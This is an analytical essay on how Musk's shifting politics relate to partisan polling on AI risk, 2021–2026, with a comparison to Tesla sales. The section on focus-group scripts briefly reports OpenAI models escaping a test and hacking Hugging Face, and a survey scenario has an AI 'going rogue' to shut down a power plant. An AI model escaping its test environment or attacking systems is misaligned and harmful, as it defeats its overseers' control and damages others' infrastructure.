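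This is the clearest sign from that week that Musk's name could help the warning reach conservative readers. Amodei was the author, but the magazine presented the story as Musk's. But the report appeared two days before Trump's call to Huang, so we can't tell from it whether the magazine would have been as receptive after the president called the danger a hoax.

Conservatives who followed Musk closely received a more confusing message. The Free Republic user who shared his warning from the All-In Summit had shared his speech against regulation two weeks earlier. Senator Ted Cruz repeated Musk's odds of disaster that month, though he had led the Senate campaign to stop states from regulating AI. Believing that AI is dangerous did not commit either man's audience to any particular law, and Musk gave them little help in choosing one.

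Suspicion on the left was often about whether the companies were sincere. On 9 September, when people at the laboratories were already asking for someone to slow them down, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, responded on X that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

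Bores treated the danger as real, but complained that companies were privately resisting the rules they asked for publicly. Greg Casar, a progressive Democratic congressman from Texas, also treated the risk as real and called for more regulation after the attack on Hugging Face.

A harsher criticism is that executives exaggerate the danger to advertise their products, or to distract people from the harm AI already does. Left-wing critics of the industry often make this argument, and some of the researchers who objected to the 2023 pause letter made the point about distraction. But the argument is not exclusive to the left. A few days before Trump's call, Huang made a version of it at a Goldman Sachs conference, where he suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said.

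Bores suggests comparing what the executives say with the laws they support, which is a better way to judge them than guessing at their motives. By that standard Musk did well in 2024, when he backed SB 1047 despite some disadvantage to his own company. He did less well in 2026, when he praised a warning but declined the remedy and proposed a voluntary scheme that would hardly slow him down.

Coxon's resignation is also hard to explain with the advertising theory. He quit his job to say that the company's work was too dangerous, while it was preparing one of the largest share sales in history.

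## What polls show about party and fear of AI, 2021 to 2026

American pollsters have asked whether AI in general worries people, whether it could destroy humanity, and whether anyone should restrain it. Someone can fear losing their job to AI and never think about extinction, or fear extinction and still distrust regulation. None of the questions in this section mentions Musk, so the answers can show only whether public opinion changed when his position did.

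### Concern about AI in daily life

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) lists six rounds. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in November 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, then jumped to 52 percent by August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent ever since. (In 2021 the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the first figure is not perfectly comparable.)

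Overall concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but it has risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The Democratic share had been 31 percent in 2021 and 46 percent in 2023. The Republican share had fallen nine points since 2023, which implies 59 percent that year. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that Republicans led by about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, though Pew's figures give a lead of 13 points in 2023.

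Subtracting Democrats from Republicans gives the gap in each year, and the change between 2023 and 2025 is

$$(50-51)-(59-46)=-14$$

The same numbers, grouped by party instead of by year, show who moved:

$$(50-59)-(51-46)=-9-5=-14$$

Republicans' falling concern accounts for nine of the 14 points and Democrats' rising concern for the other five.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point change in the gap between the parties. The margin of error for the whole 2025 sample of 5,023 adults was 1.6 points, according to Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site. If each party supplied about half the sample, the margin is roughly 2.3 points for either party, 3.2 for the gap between them, and 4.5 for a change in that gap between two surveys of this size. The one-point gap in 2025 is therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

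The timing suggests that Musk's turn to the right was not the cause. Pew's first round came six months before he said he would vote Republican. By the summer of 2023 he had bought Twitter, signed the pause letter and warned Tucker Carlson's viewers about AI, yet the gap between the parties had hardly changed. Concern had risen by 15 points among Democrats and by roughly 13 among Republicans. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a much better explanation for such a large rise in both parties.

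The gap closed during the next 22 months. In that time Musk endorsed Trump, Trump won the election and repealed Biden's AI order, and Musk went to work for him. Dates alone can't separate the two men's influence, because they were allies for most of the period. Pew began its June 2025 survey four days after they quarrelled publicly on 5 June.

The direction of the change is more informative. Republicans' concern fell while Musk was at his most popular with them, and Democrats' concern rose. This suggests that he neither persuaded Republicans to take AI more seriously nor discredited the worry among Democrats. Trump's return fits both changes better, since he and Vance were telling Republicans that AI was an opportunity. But 15 points of the 20-point rise among Democrats came while Biden was president, so Trump can explain only the last 5.

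Musk might still have had some effect. Republican concern could have dropped further without his warnings. He may also have made Democrats more worried about AI as one of its owners, since those who loathe him have an obvious reason to dislike the idea of his controlling a very powerful technology. That effect would be separate from making them doubt his warnings.

Age probably explains little of the change. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. Young voters lean Democratic, but even if people under 30 made up a quarter of Democrats, the five-point increase among them from 2023 to 2025 would have raised concern among all Democrats by only about one point.

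*Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a 2025 survey by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, also found the parties close together, with 38 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expecting AI to do the economy more harm than good. The parties were much further apart by the autumn of 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Calling the risks "very serious" is a stricter test than Pew's, so the 24-point gap between the parties is not directly comparable with Pew's figures.

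### Whom people trust with AI

The effect of Trump's return is clearest in polls about trust in the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a survey from 2024, when Biden was president, with one from February 2026. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats did. The gap between the parties swung by 29 points, about twice as much as the gap in general concern about AI. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so this swing can be explained without anything specific to AI or Musk.

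Views of AI companies moved the same way, though by less. In 2024 about 60 percent of each party had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 that share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats.

In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known brands by reputation, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios also found widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. John Gerzema, who heads the Harris Poll, said all AI companies had shifted to the right except Anthropic, which had a gap of only one point.

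Musk and Trump treated OpenAI very differently. Musk had been suing the company and calling Altman untrustworthy, while Trump had announced Stargate with Altman at the White House. If Republicans took their opinion of AI companies from Musk, their opinion of OpenAI should have fallen relative to Democrats', but it rose relative to Democrats' instead. Anthropic also fits this pattern, because it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The gaps between the parties don't show whether Republicans warmed to OpenAI or Democrats cooled on it, and Democrats had other reasons to cool, including fear for their jobs.

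### Whether AI could destroy humanity

At first, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to see AI as a possible extinction threat. In a YouGov poll of registered voters for the pro-regulation think tank AIPI, which the radio station WIOD reported in August 2023, 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans said that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Musk had declared himself a Republican voter more than a year earlier, and most Democrats disliked him, but they evidently did not treat extinction as a worry that belonged to his side.

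But almost anyone can agree that something "could someday" happen. YouGov has also asked how concerned people are about AI ending humanity, which comes closer to measuring worry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. The share who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives.

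That comparison is the best evidence on extinction, because it concerns that danger specifically and covers the whole period of Musk's alliance with Trump. Conservatives ended up almost exactly as worried as before, despite three years of warnings from Musk, whom most Republicans liked, and despite Trump's enthusiasm for AI. The two influences might have cancelled out, but it's simpler to suppose that neither was strong. Liberals became far more worried about extinction, so it's hard to argue that Musk, who was famous for talking about the danger, discredited it with them.

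Many Democrats call themselves moderates rather than liberals, so the gap between the parties is probably smaller than the 17 points between liberals and conservatives. Two other polls support this. From 18 February to 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Forty-six percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were. In September, Politico asked over 2,000 adults how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a "moderate" chance. About 17 percent of each group were "almost certain" of it.

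How many Americans fear extinction depends heavily on the question:

- 76 percent of voters in the 2023 poll for AIPI thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence;
- 63 percent in the Politico poll saw a real possibility that it would destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*;
- 43 percent told YouGov (2025) in late June 2025 that they were very or somewhat concerned about it;
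- 22 percent agreed in a poll by YouGov (2026) that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

The last statement came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for many years, though the pollsters did not tell respondents that. Half of Americans disagreed with the statement, which makes no exception for luck or for someone finding a solution.

These answers are not careful estimates of probability. In an earlier YouGov survey, 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62 percent said the same of an act of God and 25 percent of an alien invasion. It is still worth comparing the parties on a single question, since both were asked it in the same words, but comparing one party's answer in one poll with the other party's answer in another would be meaningless.

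Concern also rises and falls with events. YouGov's figure rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June. The June survey had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of four points, so a six-point change is only just large enough to take seriously.

### Slowing down and making rules

Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence* (2023) found that both Democrats and Republicans were more worried that the government would regulate chatbots too little than too much.

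In early 2026, majorities of both parties still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March, and 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans held this view. The survey also found that 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the survey.

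The parties agreed more about the speed of AI development. A YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May 2026 found that 77 percent of Democrats, 69 percent of independents and 68 percent of Republicans thought it was moving too fast. Three weeks later, in the survey that included Yudkowsky's statement, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought so. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59 percent of voters agreed in a January Fox News poll.

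If these polls are comparable, a fair number of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast but did not think the government had regulated it too little. That fits an ordinary Republican distrust of regulation, which Governor Ducey showed when he questioned Musk in 2017. It also means Republicans and Democrats can disagree about rules without disagreeing about the danger.

The Politico poll from September shows the same pattern within a single sample. Trump voters were 10 points less likely than Harris voters to see at least a moderate chance of destruction, but 14 points less likely to say companies should pause development (44 percent compared with 58 percent). Forty percent of Trump voters wanted companies to keep building powerful AI because of its possible benefits, compared with 28 percent of Harris voters. Goddard adds that Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China.

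Some of the strongest polling support for a halt comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for one. In October 2025 it reported that just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. A year later Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, described a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

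The most recent party figures on the speed of AI development come from a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

The table groups the party figures by subject, in date order. A positive gap means Republicans were more worried or more supportive of restraint than Democrats, and a negative gap means the opposite.

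| When | Pollster and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General concern** | | | | | |
| 1–7 Nov. 2021 | Pew Research Center, adults | More concerned than excited | 31 | about 46 | about +15 |
| 31 July–6 Aug. 2023 | Pew Research Center, adults | More concerned than excited | 46 | 59 | +13 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | Pew Research Center, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited | 51 | 50 | −1 |
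| 18–21 Sept. 2026 | YouGov, including 1,401 registered voters | Risks of AI are very serious | 53 | 29 | −24 |
| **Extinction** | | | | | |
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42 (liberals) | 45 (conservatives) | +3 |
| Aug. 2023 (published) | YouGov for AIPI, registered voters | AI could someday threaten human existence | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 18 Feb.–1 March 2026 | YouGov, 2,177 adult citizens | Concerned about "a technology" ending humanity | 46 | 37 | −9 |
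| Sept. 2026 | Politico, over 2,000 adults | At least a moderate chance AI destroys humanity | 70 (Harris voters) | 60 (Trump voters) | −10 |
| Sept. 2026 | YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61 (liberals) | 44 (conservatives) | −17 |
| **Speed and rules** | | | | | |
| 17 Feb.–20 March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | −24 |
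| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 77 | 68 | −9 |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| Sept. 2026 | Politico, over 2,000 adults | Companies should pause development | 58 (Harris voters) | 44 (Trump voters) | −14 |
| 24–28 Sept. 2026 | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76 | 54 | −22 |

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in every poll up to 2023, and Democrats were more worried in every poll from 2026. Musk moved to the right before the first group of polls ended, and Trump returned to office between the two groups.

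### Before and after Trump called the danger a hoax

Trump's remarks of 14 September 2026 offer a chance to see how a party cue affects opinion. The ideal test would ask similar samples the same question a few days before and a few days after. The closest comparison is between YouGov's poll of 9–11 May and AP-NORC's of 24–28 September, which both asked how fast AI was moving and had almost no undecided respondents. The share who thought it was moving too fast fell from 68 to 54 percent among Republicans but only from 77 to 76 percent among Democrats.

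YouGov surveys volunteers, while AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. This difference could account for some of the change, but only if it affected Republicans and barely affected Democrats. Differences in how the pollsters classify independents would matter little, because independents and Republicans gave nearly identical answers in May.

Most other events between May and late September, such as the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay, should have made people more anxious, but Republicans became less likely to say that AI was moving too fast. Trump's opposition is the most natural explanation, though he had been promoting AI for much longer than two weeks, and the midterm campaign may have hardened opinions on its own.

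This does not show that Republicans chose Trump over Musk. The two men disagreed about whether the danger was real, but their positions on speed were less clearly opposed. Landymore and others reported that Musk had endorsed Amodei's slowdown, but Musk later said he had been referring to the danger. Republicans could have heard either version, so we can't tell from their answers about speed which man they believed. Questions about the danger are a better test, and on those Trump seems to have persuaded fewer people.

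About eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Someone who thought the danger was a hoax would have little reason to give that answer. The parties split over competing with other countries and protecting the environment, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

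Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If Republicans make up a third of adults, the share YouGov uses to weight its samples, about half of them would have to be concerned to reach that total, even if 85 percent of everyone else was. Quinnipiac also found that the share of adults expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life had barely changed, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent in September.

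In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about Musk's scenario, in which AI agents do so on their own. In the Politico poll, only 26 percent of Americans agreed that AI leaders talk about extinction to market their products, a suspicion that Jensen Huang and some left-wing critics share.

Republicans were also unsure how to judge Trump's AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked about his performance overall and on AI.

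| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 37 | 4 | 77 | 32 |
| Approve of his handling of AI policy | 19 | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| Disapprove of his handling of AI policy | 52 | 86 | 18 | 50 |
| Not sure about his handling of AI policy | 29 | 10 | 42 | 36 |
| Put safety before innovation in AI | 76 | 80 | 73 | 77 |

Almost half of the Republicans who approved of Trump as president did not say they approved of him on AI, and most of these said they were "not sure". Nearly as many Democrats disapproved of his AI policy as disapproved of him, so many were probably judging him rather than the policy. When Trump takes a position, he may therefore move his opponents at least as much as his supporters, but in the opposite direction.

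AP-NORC found somewhat higher approval of Trump on AI, with 31 percent approving and 67 percent disapproving (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The results differ mostly because the pollsters recorded different shares of people as undecided.

Democrats had no clear advantage on AI despite Trump's poor ratings. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small lead on which party would handle AI better. In an AP-NORC poll two weeks later, the parties were effectively tied, with Democrats at 23 percent and Republicans at 21. The most common answer, at 39 percent, was that neither party could be trusted with AI.

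## Tests of Musk as a messenger, and the comparison with electric cars

Almost nobody has tested whether Musk's name makes a warning about AI more or less convincing. The closest research is some focus groups, a poll by a campaign group and a few surveys of trust. The evidence about his cars is much better, because sales figures show what buyers did after he turned to the right.

### A warning from three chief executives

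In the summer of 2026 Engagious, a firm that tests messages on audiences, looked for a script that would win support for AI safety rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, one on 28 and 29 July and the other on 13 and 20 August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard the script in separate groups. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage.

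The script started with problems people already knew about, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophe. In July, it cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like guesswork in July, but it now seemed real to participants, including conservatives.

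Engagious' summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or whether chance could explain it. The firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better, and admitted that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood. These changes may explain some of the success in August.

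The July script can't isolate Musk's influence either, because it named three people at once. He might have made conservatives more receptive while Altman made them less so. Altman was unpopular overall. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP National CEO Poll June 2025* (2025) found that 14 percent of respondents had a favourable opinion of him, 50 percent had an unfavourable one and the rest weren't sure. But by 2026 OpenAI had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, and Anthropic's was about the same in both parties, so there is no particular reason to think that the other two people named in the script drove conservatives away.

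If Musk's name strongly swayed people on the right, conservatives should have found the July argument at least somewhat persuasive. They heard it almost seven weeks before Trump called the danger a hoax, so they weren't simply repeating him. The liberals' favorable reaction also counts somewhat against the idea that Musk discredits any warning he gives, though they might have liked the script even better without him.

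Engagious found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Campaigners who want those rules may therefore not need to convince conservatives that AI could cause extinction, with or without Musk's help.

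### Musk against Andreessen

The most favourable result for Musk comes from the AIPI poll that Transformer reported in January 2025, in which 76 percent of Republicans preferred his views on AI to Marc Andreessen's. Among all voters, 62 percent wanted the Trump administration to focus on Musk's AI policy proposals, and 11 percent preferred Andreessen's.

Those figures imply that Musk did fairly well outside his own party too. If Republicans made up between a third and two-fifths of the sample, about 53 to 55 percent of everyone else must have chosen him for the total to reach 62 percent. Many of them presumably disliked him but could still prefer his ideas on AI to those of an investor who wanted less regulation.

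Transformer paraphrases the question without quoting it. The wording matters because, if the pollsters described the two men's policies, people may have been choosing a policy and ignoring the names. AIPI's questions often describe policies. In a survey of 1,228 people on 19–21 January 2025, AIPI (2025) described two approaches to regulation and named no advocate for either. One would make companies adopt safety measures and get a government board's approval before releasing their most advanced models. The other would leave AI systems unregulated and hold only their users responsible. Republicans preferred the safety rules by 74 percent to 8, and Democrats by 74 to 7.

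Almost as many Republicans chose safety rules with no name attached (74 percent) as chose Musk (76 percent). This suggests his name added little support among Republicans, and it may have reduced support among everyone else. Two polls with different questions can't establish either point, but the similar results are a good reason not to treat the 76 percent as a measure of Musk's influence.

AIPI also has an interest in the result. AIPI's *New Poll* says the institute uses polling to build relationships with lawmakers, and argues that politicians have an incentive to slow AI down because most voters want that. A poll showing that Republicans wanted Musk to spend time on AI was useful to AIPI just as he was gaining power. This doesn't mean the institute invented the answers, but it did choose Musk's opponent. Trump, whom Republicans knew and liked, would have been a much harder test.

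### Quotations with the names removed

Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI does poorly with voters even when they don't know it is his. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, reported in full in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters quotations from five public figures in random order, without names. Andreessen had written that AI was possibly the best thing civilization had ever created and that developing it was a moral obligation. Thirty-two percent of voters agreed and 31 percent disagreed.

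Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI should cultivate "moral discernment", and 44 percent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against "the working man". Thirty-eight percent shared Altman's hopes for scientific progress, and 35 percent agreed with David Sacks's call to cut red tape.

Voters didn't know who had said each quotation, and the percentages are for all voters, not Trump's supporters, so the results don't show that conservatives trust Hawley and the Pope more than Silicon Valley. Some quotations were also much easier to agree with than others. Hardly anyone objects to moral discernment, whereas agreeing with Hawley means accepting that AI is undermining America. The survey did not include Musk.

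Toscano and Stone did vary a political label in another part of the survey. They described a hypothetical candidate for Congress to each person, randomly choosing the candidate's party and position on AI. Republican-leaning voters in the most Republican states reacted badly to Republican candidates who wanted to block state AI laws, but those in other states did not. The result suggests that a Republican label won't make every AI policy acceptable to Republicans, though people are poor judges of what would change their vote.

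Sixty-nine percent of voters also supported major penalties for a company whose AI "went rogue" and shut down a power plant, a scenario that resembles loss of control. Like the second Engagious script, this scenario was concrete and did not need a famous person to vouch for it.

### Do people trust Musk on AI?

Most young Americans do not trust Musk on AI, but they do not trust other technology leaders much more. In August 2026 CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, 30 percent trusted Musk and 35 percent trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the most trusted of the nine. Gizmodo reports that about 70 percent distrusted Musk and about 75 percent distrusted Amodei.

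The gap in trust between Musk and Amodei was smaller than one might expect among young adults, who lean Democratic. They may think that no one who profits from AI would be careful with it. However, neither report breaks down the answers by party, and a person can distrust Musk's conduct and still believe his warning. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason to distrust the people building it.

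His reputation does seem to affect how people see his AI company, xAI. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) asked people in an open question whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies. Most didn't know enough to tell them apart, but xAI and the software company Palantir attracted the most negative comments. Feelings about Musk and Grok came up often enough that the pollsters gave them a separate section.

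### What Musk's politics did to Tesla

Economists have clearer evidence of how he affected Tesla. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in American counties from March 2020 to April 2025. It compares counties with different shares of Democratic voters, before and after Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022.

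Tesla sales were already growing faster in Democratic counties than in Republican ones, so the researchers measured how that trend changed instead of simply comparing sales. Before the purchase, an entirely Democratic county would have gained about 0.15 Teslas a month on an entirely Republican one, for every 10,000 vehicles on the road. Afterwards it would have lost about 0.05 a month. The difference, roughly 0.2 Teslas a month, is their estimate of how quickly Musk's effect grew. Sales of other electric cars and hybrids sped up by almost exactly the same amount, which suggests that people who avoided Tesla mostly bought something similar from another company.

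If the earlier trend had continued, Tesla would have sold about a million more cars by April 2025. A direct comparison with other electric and hybrid cars gave a loss of 1.26 million. By these estimates, Tesla would have sold 67 to 83 percent more cars without Musk's politics, and his competitors sold 17 to 22 percent more than they otherwise would have.

The comparison between counties has the same weakness as a gap between the parties in a poll, since it can't show which side moved. Let $m_D$ and $m_R$ be the changes that Musk's politics caused in how likely Democrats and Republicans were to buy a Tesla. In a county where Democrats make up a share $d$ of voters, the loss of sales is proportional to

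$$-\left[d(m_D-m_R)+m_R\right]$$

The county data give $m_D-m_R$ but not $m_R$ alone. Gillingham and colleagues assumed that $m_R$ was zero, meaning that Musk neither attracted nor repelled Republican buyers. A YouGov poll from March 2025 offers some support for this assumption. In it, 71 percent of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't own a Tesla or wouldn't consider one. Only 3 percent of Republican voters said he drew them to the brand, and 7 percent said he put them off. Using these answers in place of zero changed the estimated loss by no more than 8 percent.

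A more serious doubt is about timing, because rival companies were releasing new electric cars in these years. If those cars appealed especially to buyers in Democratic areas, the method would attribute some of their success to Musk's politics. The gap widened faster in late 2024, when he was campaigning for Trump and preparing to join his administration, which supports the political explanation. The trade site CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* (2025) rejects the estimate but welcomes the finding that his politics helped competitors sell electric cars, since Tesla's original mission was to push them to do so.

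Surveys of buying intentions show a similar pattern. Flores, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals are less willing to buy Teslas than other electric vehicles*, ran five surveys between August 2023 and March 2025, each with 500 to 700 people. From the second survey on, they asked a random half of the participants how likely they were to buy "an electric vehicle" next time and the other half how likely they were to buy "a Tesla". Petrova (2025), in *Elon Musk’s political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals*, reports that liberals were keen on electric cars but increasingly reluctant to buy a Tesla, especially if they thought badly of Musk. Conservatives were unlikely to buy either, whatever they thought of him.

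Random assignment makes the comparison between the two questions fair, but the name "Tesla" brings to mind price and design as well as Musk. The researchers also could not randomly assign opinions of Musk, and someone who loathes him may differ from other liberals in many ways that affect which car they want.

Amanda Carrico, one of the researchers, says in CU Boulder's *Liberals hit the brakes on buying Teslas* (2025) that they expected conservatives might warm to electric cars once a conservative was promoting them, but that this did not happen. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk is winning Republican fans. Can Tesla win them over, too?* (2025) reports that Tesla's popularity was soaring among Republicans, and that Trump sat in a Model S at the White House and promised to buy one. But most of Tesla's new admirers didn't want an electric car.

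Germany is a partial exception. In December 2024 Musk wrote that only the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) could save the country. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) found that Tesla then sold up to 30 percent better in right-leaning districts than in left-leaning ones. Some AfD voters may have bought Teslas out of sympathy, or sales may only have fallen less where they lived. Overall, Tesla lost at least 6,500 sales in the first half of 2025, according to *The cost of taking sides* (IZA@LISER Network, 2026).

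### Why a warning is not a car

If AI risk worked like Tesla, Musk would have put Democrats off the subject without making Republicans more worried. The polls fit the prediction about Republicans reasonably well, since conservatives were about as worried about extinction in 2026 as in 2023. But liberals became much more worried, which doesn't fit the comparison.

One explanation is that Tesla is Musk's company, so people who oppose him can hurt him financially by buying a different car. The warning about AI isn't his, and refusing to worry about it costs him nothing. Neighbours can also see a car, and some Tesla owners put on bumper stickers saying they had bought theirs before they knew Musk was crazy. People answer pollsters privately, so they don't need to explain their answers to neighbours.

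People who dislike Musk can also get the same warning from someone else, just as Americans who gave up on Tesla could buy another electric car or a hybrid, which most apparently did. A liberal who ignores Musk can listen to Geoffrey Hinton or read about the attack on Hugging Face. The closest equivalent to Tesla is xAI, and the little evidence available on it shows Musk's unpopularity hurting the product.

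The car studies contain some evidence that dislike of Musk can spread from Tesla to electric cars in general. Flores and colleagues found that liberals became slightly less interested in electric cars of any make. Carrico suggests that this might not be a rejection of the technology, because Tesla had the best charging network and some buyers may have seen no good alternative. In California, Gillingham and colleagues found that very few of the buyers Tesla lost turned to other electric cars or plug-in hybrids, and that they probably bought conventional hybrids instead. So Musk may have slowed the switch to electric cars that he spent years promoting. Something similar could happen with AI if people came to see him as its main critic, but that is unlikely because AI has many other critics.

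The parties' starting points also differed. Electric cars were a liberal cause long before Musk moved to the right. *Do Determinants of EV Purchase Intent vary across the Spectrum* (2025) estimates that Democrats are about 14 to 16 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be strongly interested in buying one. To sell Teslas to Republicans, Musk had to overcome an existing dislike of electric cars. He didn't face that obstacle with AI, because Republicans were at first slightly more worried about it than Democrats. His failure to sell them cars therefore doesn't prove that he couldn't have persuaded them about AI.

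Flores and colleagues explain their results by saying that one disliked feature usually outweighs one liked feature. For liberals the disliked feature was Musk, and for conservatives it was the car's environmental image. If the same applied to AI, conservatives' dislike of regulation would outweigh their liking for Musk, and they would reject safety rules even when he backed them. The Engagious groups give this little support. Conservatives in those groups distrusted regulation in general but accepted specific rules, and the warning itself failed to convince them in July.

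### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that gave Americans the same warning about AI under Musk's name and under someone else's, then compared the effects by party. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Hinton and Musk have both put the danger at 10 to 20 percent, so researchers could truthfully attribute the same short statement to either man.

They would assign Democrats and Republicans at random, within each party, to five groups:

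- one that reads nothing;
- one that reads the statement without a name;
- one that reads it as Musk's;
- one that reads it as Hinton's;
- one that reads Musk on an unrelated subject, such as rockets.

Everyone would then say how worried they were about AI ending humanity, whether they supported particular safety rules, and which party they associated with the issue. The last question directly measures party coding, which almost no poll does. The researchers should also ask people in the unnamed group who they thought had made the statement, since some would guess Musk.

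For each party $p$, the effect of Musk's name is

$$c_p=Y_p(\text{Musk})-Y_p(\text{unnamed})$$

where $Y$ is the average worry in that group. If Musk wins over the right, $c_R$ should be positive. If he discredits the warning on the left, $c_D$ should be negative. The Hinton group would show whether any well-known name has a similar effect, and the rocket group whether merely thinking about Musk changes people's answers.

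The study would need to be large. Suppose about half of people say they are worried, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of $e$ at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.5\times0.5}{e^2}$$

Detecting a five-point change would require about 1,570 people per group in each party, or 15,700 across five groups and two parties. Detecting a ten-point change would require a quarter as many. A study of this size is feasible, since Afrouzi and colleagues used 13,099 people to separate the effect of presidents' words from the effect of their names.

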